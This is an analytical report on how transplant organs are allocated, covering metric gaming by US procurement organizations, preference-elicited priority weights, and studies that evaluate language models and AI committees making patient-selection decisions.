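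Mondaq's *New Federal Guidance For Organ Procurement* (2026) describes March 2026 guidance that seeks to keep procurement staff out of decisions to withdraw life support or declare death. If a patient shows signs of life after being declared dead, the staff must stop at once. The guidance also responds to allegations that organizations pressured families to consent.

CMS issued its final rule on 3 November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026), research pancreata no longer count toward the transplantation rate but still count toward the donation rate if used for islet-cell research. CMS expects 35 of the 55 areas to open to competition, 14 of them because the organization fell below the median. Two federal courts have upheld the 2020 measures. Crowell & Moring's *D.C. District Court Upholds CMS’s 2020 Organ Procurement Rule*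 (2026) reports that an appeal and several other lawsuits are pending.

Organ procurement organizations object that transplant hospitals decide whether to accept an organ. *Organ Procurement Organizations Advance Project Improving Performance Measurement and Accountability* (2026), from their trade association, AOPO, proposes measuring steps the organizations control more directly, such as how many families they approach and how many of those agree to donation. The objection has some merit, although the organizations do influence acceptance through how well they look after organs and how quickly they offer them. AOPO's *Two New Organ Procurement Organization Performance Measures Earn National Endorsement* (2026) reports that a national review body endorsed two of the proposed measures in October.

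### What reduced the gaming

The remedy with the best evidence is to replace an input that hospitals control with one they can't easily change. Intensive care use fell when it no longer raised a patient's priority for a liver. Organ procurement organizations can no longer improve their rates by overlooking potential donors, because the denominator now comes from death certificates.

Audits work best against false records. Germany now inspects every transplant program at least once every three years and requires a doctor from outside the transplant team to take part in listing decisions. Later inspections still found some serious violations, but fewer than before. In the US, scrutiny alone seems to have reduced the share of organs offered out of sequence, which fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026.

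Anagnostides and colleagues recommend randomly auditing device use and penalizing hospitals that cannot justify a device. If auditors check one listing in 20, the penalty must exceed 20 times what the hospital gains from a single manipulation, or the hospital will still benefit from gaming on average. A penalty that large is easy to defend when a hospital reports dialysis that never happened. But competent cardiologists may disagree about whether a patient needs a balloon pump, so the same penalty could deter doctors from using one on patients who do.

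Pairing measures helps when the easiest way to improve one worsens the other. A procurement organization could raise its consent rate by approaching only the families most likely to agree, but its approach rate would then fall. The 2020 measures were also a pair, and CMS had argued that each was necessary. Pairing them did not prevent organizations from using research pancreata to improve their scores, because one pancreas could raise both measures.

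The rules have been slow to change. CMS warned organizations in January 2024 that only islet-cell research counted, yet recoveries for research rose again that year. The new rule takes effect on 4 January 2027, according to Legis1's *Medicare Opens Organ Procurement Service Areas to Competition*. The tighter criteria for heart status 2 came almost seven years after the six statuses were introduced. An agency could shorten these delays by publishing its forecast with each new rule and committing to a review if the actual figure passes, say, twice the forecast. For the top two heart statuses, that would have led to a review when they made up 12% of new listings, less than half the share they reached.

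## Elicited preferences: setting priorities from people's choices

Allocation rules depend on many numbers that somebody had to choose, such as the 1.7 multiplier NICE applies to the most severe conditions. Some researchers propose estimating these numbers from people's choices between hypothetical patients. A priority inferred this way is called an elicited preference. Surveys on severity and age show roughly what the public favors, but an allocation formula requires exact weights.

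### From pairs of patients to weights

Researchers describe two patients, ask who should get the only available kidney, and repeat the question with many different pairs. They then fit a statistical model of how the answers depend on the differences between the patients. A common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which can also rate sports teams from the results of their matches. With two attributes it looks like this:

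ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = *g* × (A's extra years of life gained) + *w* × (A's extra years of waiting)

The researchers look for the weights *g* and *w* that best fit the answers. Suppose 73 of 100 people choose a patient who would gain ten more years of life than another who has waited equally long. Since ln(73/27) is about 1.0, each year of life gained is worth 0.10. When two patients would gain equally, 69 of 100 people choose the one who has waited four years longer. Since ln(69/31) is 0.80, each year of waiting is worth 0.20, as much as two years of life gained.

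Researchers can now use the weights to rank patients nobody was asked about. Samir would gain 15 years and has waited one, which gives a score of 1.7. Tess would gain eight years and has waited six, which gives 2.0, so Tess goes first. The model also predicts that 57 of 100 people would choose Tess over Samir, and researchers can check this by asking people to choose between the two.

### The kidney-exchange study

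Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried the whole procedure, from survey to simulated transplants, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the standard software may choose any of them.

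The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy ought to consider and which it ought not to. Eighty named age as something to consider, although the instructions had used age as an example. Fifty-three named health-related behavior, 44 named other health problems and only 18 named dependents. The researchers kept the top three and gave each attribute two values, which makes eight possible patients. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs. The resulting weights were:

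| | Rarely drank, healthy | Rarely drank, past skin cancer | Drank heavily, healthy | Drank heavily, past skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.103 | 0.036 |
| Aged 70 | 0.070 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

The chance that a respondent chooses one patient over another is the first patient's weight divided by the sum of both weights. By this formula, respondents would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank about 60% of the time.

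The weights reflect how many people favor a patient, not how strongly they favor that patient. If everyone slightly preferred a patient without a history of cancer to one with it, the gap between the two patients' weights would be enormous. So although the top weight is four times the next one, saving the first patient isn't necessarily four times as important.

Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties, so the software never selected fewer transplants to help a favored patient. In five-year simulations, the standard software matched about 62% of patients of every type. With the weights, the overall rate stayed about the same, but the software matched the most favored type nearly twice as often as the least favored. Almost all of the change affected patients whose own or donor's blood type made them hard to match.

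The researchers then replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, and the matches hardly changed. Little more than the order of the survey's weights had to be right for breaking ties. A score that adds up several attributes needs more accurate weights, because the size of each one affects the ranking.

### Continuous scores in the United States

The US has begun to replace its classes of patients with scores of this kind, in which every attribute adds points and no class automatically outranks another. Lungs switched in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the maximum points for each goal before and after a change that took effect in May 2026:

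| Goal | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies and height that make a match harder) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access (children and past living donors) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Short distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

Only some of these weights came from preference exercises. According to Valapour and colleagues, the network used several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis to set the weights for biology at 15% of the score and access at 20%. For urgency, survival and distance, the network's lung committee wanted simulations of how different weights would affect patients. The network also invited patients, families and transplant staff to compare pairs of competing goals.

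A revealed preference analysis can use past decisions instead of a survey, as Wood and colleagues did with the 2021 liver rankings. They found that being under 18 was worth about 28 MELD points when the donor was younger than 11, but less than 3 when the donor was an adult under 70. A committee can use these figures to see what its rules imply, which may surprise some members, but not to determine whether the rules are right. The analysis also produced no weight for survival after a transplant because it did not include that attribute.

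Lungs were still the only organs with a continuous score in late 2026. OPTN had been developing one with the same five goals for kidneys and pancreases, but HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, told OPTN to pause this work until it had dealt with organs offered out of sequence (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026). In October 2026, HealthDay still described the six statuses as the current system for hearts.

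*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports good early results for lungs, with more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The score still needed a correction to its blood type points within seven months.

The 2026 change was meant to shorten travel and so reduce the number of lungs offered out of sequence. The network raised the weight of distance from 10% to 15% and also changed how quickly points fall with distance. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got 1.3 fewer points than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points. The extra 600 miles used to offset three months of expected survival after a transplant and now offset 23 months. Nine points is also nearly twice the most that a patient can receive for a hard-to-match blood type. A survey about percentages would have missed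 most of this change, so people need to see the trade-offs between actual patients.

### What a coin toss reveals

To justify an allocation rule by elicited preferences, one has to accept that:

- people's choices reveal their values
- those values are stable
- the model has the right form
- an average of many people's values may bind everyone, including those who disagree

Most surveys force respondents to choose, which makes it harder to infer their values. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) put 15 kidney cases to two groups and let only one group answer "flip a coin", which it did 30% of the time. In the other group, the more popular patient in each pair received five times as many votes as the less popular one.

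If people chose a coin toss because they saw no difference between the patients, counting each toss as half a vote for each patient should give the same ratio. Counting them this way gave 3.4 to 1, while leaving them out gave 7.9 to 1. The more popular patients still led however the tosses were counted, but a model fitted to these ratios would produce quite different weights.

When two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, respondents who had to choose between them overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when given the option. Forcing a choice can therefore create a large penalty for a difference that most people consider too small to matter.

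In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations for indecision. The usual explanation, that people flip a coin when the patients seem nearly equal, gave the best fit for only 29 of the 106 participants who ever used the coin. Others seemed to avoid choosing when both patients had strong claims. Researchers who add a coin option to a survey therefore still have to decide how to interpret its use.

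### Changing answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants gave enough answers to analyze. They departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time on pairs that divided the group, and at most 1% of the time on easy pairs. Only five people never changed an answer.

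Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered inconsistently. They took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, and they changed their minds most often when their other answers implied that the two patients were nearly tied.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the case, 6–20% of answers changed. The models fitted to each session also diverged over time. One standard model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

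Random mistakes do limited damage to an average. If 70% of people favor a patient and everyone gives the wrong answer 13% of the time, about 65% of the answers still favor that patient, so the measured preference is weaker but keeps its direction. Lasting changes in how people choose are harder to deal with. Some participants relied more and more on a single attribute as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would be a reason to use their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to use their later ones. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

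Some people also change their minds when they have to give reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgments. One participant had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but later decided it was relevant as a sign of quality of life. If discussion improves people's judgment, a quick survey records their views too early.

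### Rules that don't add up

In the simple model, each extra year or child adds the same amount to a patient's score. Half of the people interviewed did not reason that way. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children, but not how many. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, when they thought the danger of staying on dialysis became serious. Others gave weight only to young children.

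Suppose everyone surveyed cares only whether a patient has children. About 73% choose a patient with one child over a patient with none, the same share choose a patient with two over a patient with none, and respondents split evenly between a patient with one and a patient with two. The simple model gives each child a weight of about 0.5. The correct weights are 1.0 for the first child and 0 for the second, so the model halves the first weight and wrongly implies that respondents prefer a patient with two children to a patient with one.

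More flexible models can handle thresholds, but they need more answers from each person. Even with a suitable model, limited data can make people look less consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the predictions. Models of the same person from different days made the same prediction for 80% of all possible pairs. For simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the figure was only 89%, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency could come from fitting a model to 60 answers. For models of different people, the figure was 73%, only slightly lower than for models of the same person.

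### Whose average, and what it may decide

Averaging people's preferences can produce a policy that nobody supports. If half the public cares only about waiting time and the other half only about years gained, the estimated weights will mix the two. That may be a fair compromise, but it has to be justified as fair to people who disagree, because the weights don't represent a view they share.

The average may also contain prejudice. Nearly everyone interviewed rejected race, gender, religion and sexual orientation as criteria without being asked about them, and most participants in the kidney-exchange study found race unacceptable. Criteria that seem more acceptable can have similar effects. Some interviewees wanted to give lower priority to patients who had committed serious violent crimes, while others feared that this would add to existing bias. If two groups commit the same number of crimes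 but the police catch twice as many offenders in one, a penalty for a criminal record affects twice as many people in that group.

Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a count of preferences treats people as equals only if it leaves out preferences about what others should get. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude almost every answer in these surveys, because respondents are choosing between strangers. A narrower rule seems better. Surveys can help an agency decide how to balance aims it could defend to the patients who lose out, such as years gained and time waited, but they shouldn't decide whether some patients deserve less because of who they are or how they have lived.

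Applying this rule requires knowing the reasons for people's choices. Some interviewees counted past drinking because they thought it predicted how well a patient would look after the kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the disease. Both groups would choose the lighter drinker, so an agency would have to ask respondents why they chose as they did. It could then test the prediction against transplant records and give drinking only as much weight as the results support.

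The samples are another weakness. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models' answers with people's, notes that the human data come mainly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations. The 289 people whose choices ranked 70-year-olds so low had an average age of 37, and the oldest was 70. Long studies also lose participants, and the analysis in *Moral Change or Noise?* covers fewer than a third of the 1,410 people who took part. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which they think would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

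### An elicited preference is also a proxy

An agency that consults the public wants to know what people would support after thinking it over, but it records which of two strangers they pick. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, each choice took less than nine seconds on average. The weights estimated from such choices are a proxy for people's considered values and can misrepresent them.

Elicited preferences still have advantages over weights that a committee chooses without consulting anyone. Survey designers have to state each trade-off in terms that a patient can understand and dispute. For lungs, they could have asked whether 600 extra miles should count as much as 23 months of life. The network's board voted for that exchange rate in November 2025 as an emergency measure and invited public comment afterward. Several people who responded to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution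 Policy* wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. It expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts it permanently, so there is still time for a survey.

A survey also shows how divided people are. For one pair of patients in Boerstler and colleagues' study, 53% of answers favored one patient and 47% the other. With a split that close, a committee can't claim that the public has decided the matter, and it could reasonably give both patients the same priority.

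## Language models that choose between patients

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text how to answer written requests. When a researcher describes two patients who need the same kidney and asks which should get it, the model usually picks one. No document lists how much each factor counts in the choice, so researchers have to infer this from the model's answers, as they do with people.

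Some hospitals are considering language models for real decisions. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, for example, has a project that would help surgeons decide whether to accept a donor kidney.

Studies of these models can show that a model predicts what happens to patients, which researchers can check against medical records, or that it gives the same answers as people, which they can check against surveys. Neither finding shows that the model decides well. A model could predict every death correctly and still be used for a bad aim, and one that copies the public's answers would also reproduce the prejudices in those answers.

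In a typical survey test, researchers give the model the same cases that people saw and ask for a choice in a fixed format. They repeat each case many times because the model's answers can vary at random. If 60 of 100 people chose Uma over Victor and the model chooses Uma every time, its answers match the majority's but don't reflect how divided people were. Running one model repeatedly is more like asking one person many times than polling many people. Comparing the model's choices with people's is still useful, because a hospital would probably use the same model for all its cases.

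### Kidney choices compared with people's

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, most of which newer models have since replaced. Across 14 pairs of patients, when nothing else differed, the models nearly always favored the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, favored patients with fewer dependents. People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the eight models with reported figures did so in 0.2% to 6%.

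The researchers also used the eight patient types from the kidney-exchange study, which differed in age, drinking and past skin cancer. Every model agreed with people about the two highest-ranked types and the two lowest. In ranking the four types in between, people put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages.

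Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. They chose a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, though the weights from the kidney-exchange study imply that about two-thirds of people would choose the 70-year-old. Philosophers call this a lexical priority, meaning that one attribute decides the choice and the others count only when patients tie on it. Few people in the surveys chose that way.

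The models often sided with the minority on pairs of patients that had divided people in earlier research. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to how many hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time. They rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option, although people often did. Rewording the option as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

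The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. They took 40 kidney choices from each of 132 people, trained four small models on each person's first 30 choices, and tested them on the last 10. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a person's choice.

| | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin toss, before | With a coin toss, after |
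|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, and no model could have reached 100%, because people disagreed about the same cases. But a decision tree, a simple flowchart of questions about the patients, did about as well as the best language model. Fine-tuning also taught the models to toss coins, but usually not in the cases where people did. More than 60% of the models' coin tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

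### The gap between judgment and consequence

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) tested 12 much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on whether patients who damaged their own health should get lower priority. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, making 19 configurations. The human answers came from an earlier survey with the same questions.

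In every case, Patient A has no harmful habit, while Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or, sometimes, eats badly. One set of questions is about how responsible B is for the habit, the kidney failure and not getting the kidney. In another set, B has given up the habit, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prognosis as A. The model or person can give the kidney to A or B, or decide at random.

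| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the habit (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| B is responsible for the kidney failure (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| B is responsible for not getting the kidney (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Decided at random | 29% | 83% |
| Choosing on the basis of B's habit is unfair (1–7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |

About 68% of people gave the kidney to A. The models' ratings of responsibility were close to people's, but their allocations were very different. The paper's title refers to this gap. One exception was Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose A and never decided at random.

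The ratings and allocations in the table come from different sets of cases, so the gap between them looks clearer than it is. In the cases where the models also had to allocate the kidney, they rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.89 out of 7, well below people's 5.17. Most of this difference comes from versions in which B could not have known the risk. When B had known it, the models' average rating was 5.07, but they still chose A only 24% of the time. The gap between ratings and allocations is therefore real for patients who knew the risk, although even then the models rated B as less responsible than people did.

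When B had no easy way to learn about the danger, the models chose A only 7.5% of the time. People's ratings of B barely depended on what B could have known. It is hard to blame someone for a risk that nobody around them knew about, so on this point the models' answers seem more defensible than people's.

The share of random decisions also fell from 83% to 64% when Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation. Their claim that reasoning widens the gap needs some qualification, because extended reasoning raised most models' ratings of responsibility, but the increase in random decisions came mainly from two models. In the other five, the share choosing A was 5% or less with or without extended reasoning.

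These results differ from the earlier finding that models rarely flip a coin, and Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases. Patients in the earlier tests differed in age, health or dependents, which gave a model a basis for choosing, while here A and B differed only in a past habit. Wording can't explain the difference, because changing "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" lowered the share only from 79% to 74% in the five models retested. The newer generation of models may explain part of the difference, since only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies.

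Five models also had to give reasons. In 97% of the cases where they rated B highly responsible but decided at random, the written reasons acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and the researchers sorted the reasons by keywords. A lottery between two patients with equal prospects is a respectable policy, so the models' failure to match the majority here doesn't show that they decided badly.

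### The same candidates in a different order

A model that ranks real patients should at least apply simple rules correctly and give the same answer when a case is repeated. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all now outdated, on records from the US transplant network.

The first task was to judge whether a kidney suited a candidate. The researchers counted a donor and candidate as a suitable pair if their blood types were compatible, their heights were within 12.5 cm of each other and their weights were within 15 kg. Even when the prompt stated these rules, the models were right only 80% to 88% of the time. Answering "unsuitable" every time would have scored 60%, and a spreadsheet applying the rules would have scored 100%. Claude never approved an unsuitable pair, but it rejected half of the suitable ones.

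For the second task, the researchers made 20 lists of 15 candidates, all suitable for the kidney on offer, and asked the models for either the best candidate or a full ranking. They repeated each request 15 times, using three different orders of the candidates. They then repeated the whole task with blood type, height and weight removed from the records. Of the candidates, 41% were White and 32% were women. The table shows how often the models' first choice was from each group.

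| | White, full record | White, shorter record | Women, full record | Women, shorter record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 16% | 31% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 18% | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 27% | 47% | 33% | 26% |

A group's share of the kidneys can differ from its share of the candidates without bias, since one group may have waited longer. But waiting times can't explain these swings, because the candidates were the same in both versions. Blood type is a reason to move a few candidates, since people with type AB can accept a kidney of any type and so have more chances of a match. It doesn't explain, though, why Claude's choices shifted away from White candidates while Gemini's shifted toward them.

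The rankings were also unstable. With the full record, a candidate's place in GPT-4o's ranking typically varied by about three positions from one run to the next, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the other two models. MELD always gives the same score for the same blood results. A hospital could steady the ranking by averaging many runs, but any consistent preference for one group would remain. Removing ethnicity from the records would address that preference more directly, though a candidate's home state or level of education can partly reveal their ethnicity.

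### In the Moment: a model for each medic

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to match models to individual people. Its In the Moment program began with battlefield triage, where experienced medics often disagree about whom to treat first. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four attributes on which medics differ:

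- how much weight they give to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation
- how much they favor patients from their own unit
- how much they protect their own safety
- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the patients they have

A medic first answers test cases that measure these attributes. A language model then rates each available option on the attributes, and a separate statistical formula uses the ratings to pick the option that best fits the medic (Kitware, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, 2026). Kitware is one of the program's contractors.

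An earlier version relied on the language model alone. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios and labeled the options as high or low on attributes such as fairness. To make a model favor fairness, they asked it five times to decide as a very fair person would and five times as an unfair person would. Each "fair" answer counted as a vote for the option it picked, and each "unfair" answer as a vote against the option it picked. If option 1 gets four votes for and two against, and option 2 gets one for and three against, option 1 wins with a score of 2 to −2.

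With this method, Llama 2 13B picked the option with the intended label about 85% of the time, up from about 50%. Falcon 7B did not improve. Both models date from 2023, and the scenarios were deliberately written to make the labels obvious, so the result shows that researchers can steer a model's choices in clear cases.

McVay and colleagues then tested the approach on 64 military medical staff, most of whom were combat medics. Each participant saw decisions from a model tuned to their own attributes, an untuned model and models tuned to different attributes, and rated how much they trusted each model. Participants trusted a model more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to delegate to either the model tuned to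 their own attributes or the untuned one, they chose the tuned model 85% of the time.

The two results are compatible. Suppose Wendy rates every machine at about 6 out of 7 and Xavier rates every machine at about 3, but both give the tuned model half a point more. Most of the variation in trust then comes from the difference between the two raters, so the correlation is low, even though both would choose the tuned model every time. The 85% shows that the preference was common but is little evidence of how strong it was.

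### Why agreement is a proxy

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how tuning can change which patient a model treats first. A car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without tuning, Mistral 7B, a small model, treated the thief first because of the severity of the injuries. When the researchers told it to reward moral merit, it treated the other person first.

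A medic who puts great weight on merit would agree with the tuned model and would probably trust it and delegate to it. Agreement, trust and delegation would measure just as high if the thief died while waiting, because none of them records what happened to the patients. A medic who ignores merit would get a model that treated the thief first, so whether the thief lived could depend on which medic was on duty.

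There is still a good argument for tuning. When the medical facts don't settle a case, somebody's values have to, and a medic who is accountable for the outcome may have a better claim to decide than a software company. Agreement with a medic is also a reasonable proxy where the medic's habits reflect skill, such as knowing which wounds can wait. The argument is much weaker when a medical difference between the patients already gives a reason to choose, as it does here.

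The case for copying human preferences is even weaker when the preference is loyalty to one's own unit. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A model that copied a medic's preference for comrades could therefore help that medic break the law.

According to Kitware, the program's second phase has moved to cybersecurity, and DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions to the software, up from 60% in the first phase. Delegation began as a sign that people found the software trustworthy and is now a target, as in Goodhart's law. A contractor can raise the figure by building a system that makes better decisions or, more easily, one that agrees with its user more often.

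### The simulated liver committee

Hasjim, Azarfar and colleagues in Toronto simulated the committees that decide who may join the liver transplant waiting list, and published the study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in April 2026. *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from the team's hospital network, UHN, describes a group of language-model agents, each instructed to act as one committee member, such as a liver specialist, surgeon, cardiologist or social worker. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, adds that each agent concentrated on the facts relevant to its role, so the cardiologist agent focused on the patient's heart.

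The team tested the system on registry records of about 8,400 liver transplant candidates from 2004 to 2023, including how patients fared after a transplant, and on simulated patients, some with conditions that automatically rule out surgery. UHN reports that the system correctly identified 98% of the patients who should not have a transplant. It predicted benefit with 92% accuracy at six months and 95% at one year, though the conference report gives 92% for one year.

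These figures support the claim that the system can predict outcomes, but the "benefit" it predicted was closer to short-term survival than to the benefit of a transplant. The system had to judge whether a transplant was likely to improve survival at six months or one year, and approving a patient who died within that time counted as an error. Records of transplant recipients can't show how long they would have lived without a new liver.

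High accuracy is also easier to reach because most liver transplant recipients survive the short term. About 85% of UK recipients are alive after five years, so the share alive after one year must be higher. If the patients in the registry did as well, a committee that approved every recipient would be right at least 85% of the time. The 98% figure has a similar weakness, because a checklist can find patients with conditions that automatically rule out surgery.

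Testing on difficult cases would be more useful, and the system's errors occurred mostly in patients with cancer or a complicated medical history. *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care* (Kolbinger and Kather, 2026) argues that simple decision trees can't describe medicine's hardest decisions, because doctors have to reconcile varied and sometimes contradictory evidence. This is the strongest argument for using language models, which can read both a doctor's notes and a table of blood results. A decision tree could match them on the kidney pairs partly because each patient had only three attributes.

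York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* suggests that the system could make decisions more consistent and transparent. It may well, but records of transplant recipients omit the people whom committees turned away, so a system could score 95% on those records while wrongly rejecting the same kinds of patients. UHN says an international evaluation at several hospitals is under way. The evaluation would have to follow patients who were turned down by one hospital and received a liver through another to find such errors.

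### Testing the decisions themselves

To find out whether a language model decides well, an agency would first have to define the goal of the decisions. It could then run the model and the current formula on the same lists of patients and compare the results, as researchers did for the proposed US heart score. If the goal were to save the patients closest to death, the better method would rank patients at higher risk first. The model would have to do clearly better than the formula, because patients can check a formula like MELD but not a language model.

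The agency would also have to repeat the test for every new version. *The AI Agent in the Room* (Hasjim, Azafar and Lee, 2024), the first account of the simulated committee, appeared online in December 2024, 16 months before the journal published it. Developers now replace their leading models more often than every 16 months, and the kidney studies show how much two models can differ on the same patients.

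## Authority over the single case: score, clinician or appeal panel

A doctor may think a ranking is wrong for one patient, whatever method produced it. Authority over cases is the right to decide one patient's case or overrule the score for that patient. It is separate from authority over aims, which is the right to decide what the score should be designed to achieve. For example, a surgeon who refuses a liver for one patient does not change how the formula ranks the next.

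| Arrangement | Who has the last word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding score | The agency that runs the formula | UK livers from brain-dead donors, where no doctor can raise a patient's rank |
| Advisory score | The treating doctor or hospital | UK livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, where the hospital picks the patient |
| Override with reasons | The doctor, who must record why | US hospitals turning down an organ for a patient |
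| Appeal panel | Doctors from other hospitals | Exception points for US liver patients |

Most systems combine a score, a clinician and an appeal panel. For a US liver patient, the MELD score sets the order, a review board can add points, and the surgeon can refuse the organ. Officially, the surgeon cannot use a refusal to direct the liver to the patient they think needs it most.

### The argument for deferring to the score

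The case for a binding score has three premises:

1. Formulas predict outcomes better than clinicians do.
2. Better predictions lead to better decisions.
3. A formula treats like cases alike, and individual judgment does not.

If all three hold, doctors should follow the score even when they disagree with it.

Decades of research support the first premise. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' and formulas' predictions of the same outcomes, and the formulas did at least as well in all but one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6–16%.

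Meehl also described the standard exception. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor broke a leg this morning. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should overrule the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that people identify too many such exceptions.

Some kidney programs pass over several of their own higher-ranked patients for one whom they think the kidney suits better. Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, used the timing of hospitals' replies to find such choices among 27,793 US transplants from 2015 to 2018. The chosen patients had waited 2.20 years on average, compared with 2.64 for other recipients, and the people passed over waited longer for a first offer. Survival at one year did not improve significantly overall, but most kidney recipients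 live at least that long, so the study could have missed a later benefit.

Still, later studies may find a formula less accurate than first reported. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines algorithms that make decisions about individuals by predicting their outcomes. One of its examples is a sepsis prediction tool that hundreds of US hospitals installed. The manufacturer had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study found 0.63.

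The second premise is weaker. A transplant affects survival, so a forecast of survival doesn't settle who should get one. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because the umbrella has no effect on the rain, but Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem like that. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care. A hospital that used the forecast to keep them out would have removed the care that was protecting them.

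Human decisions vary. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites a study of 9,628 candidates in which US hospitals accepted between 12.3% and 61.5% of the hearts offered to their first-ranked patients, after adjustment for differences in donors, patients and geography. A formula is more consistent, but it guarantees equal treatment only to patients with equal inputs, and two patients with the same creatinine may have quite different kidney function.

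Even if the premises hold on average, they support making the score the default, not forbidding exceptions. A doctor who overruled the score only when it omitted a fact that clearly changed the patient's prognosis would do better than the score alone.

Wang and colleagues argue that such algorithms are illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. One of their reasons is that mistakes are inevitable, so people need an explanation, access to their own data and somebody who can correct the decision. Providing these uses up much of the time and money the algorithm was supposed to save.

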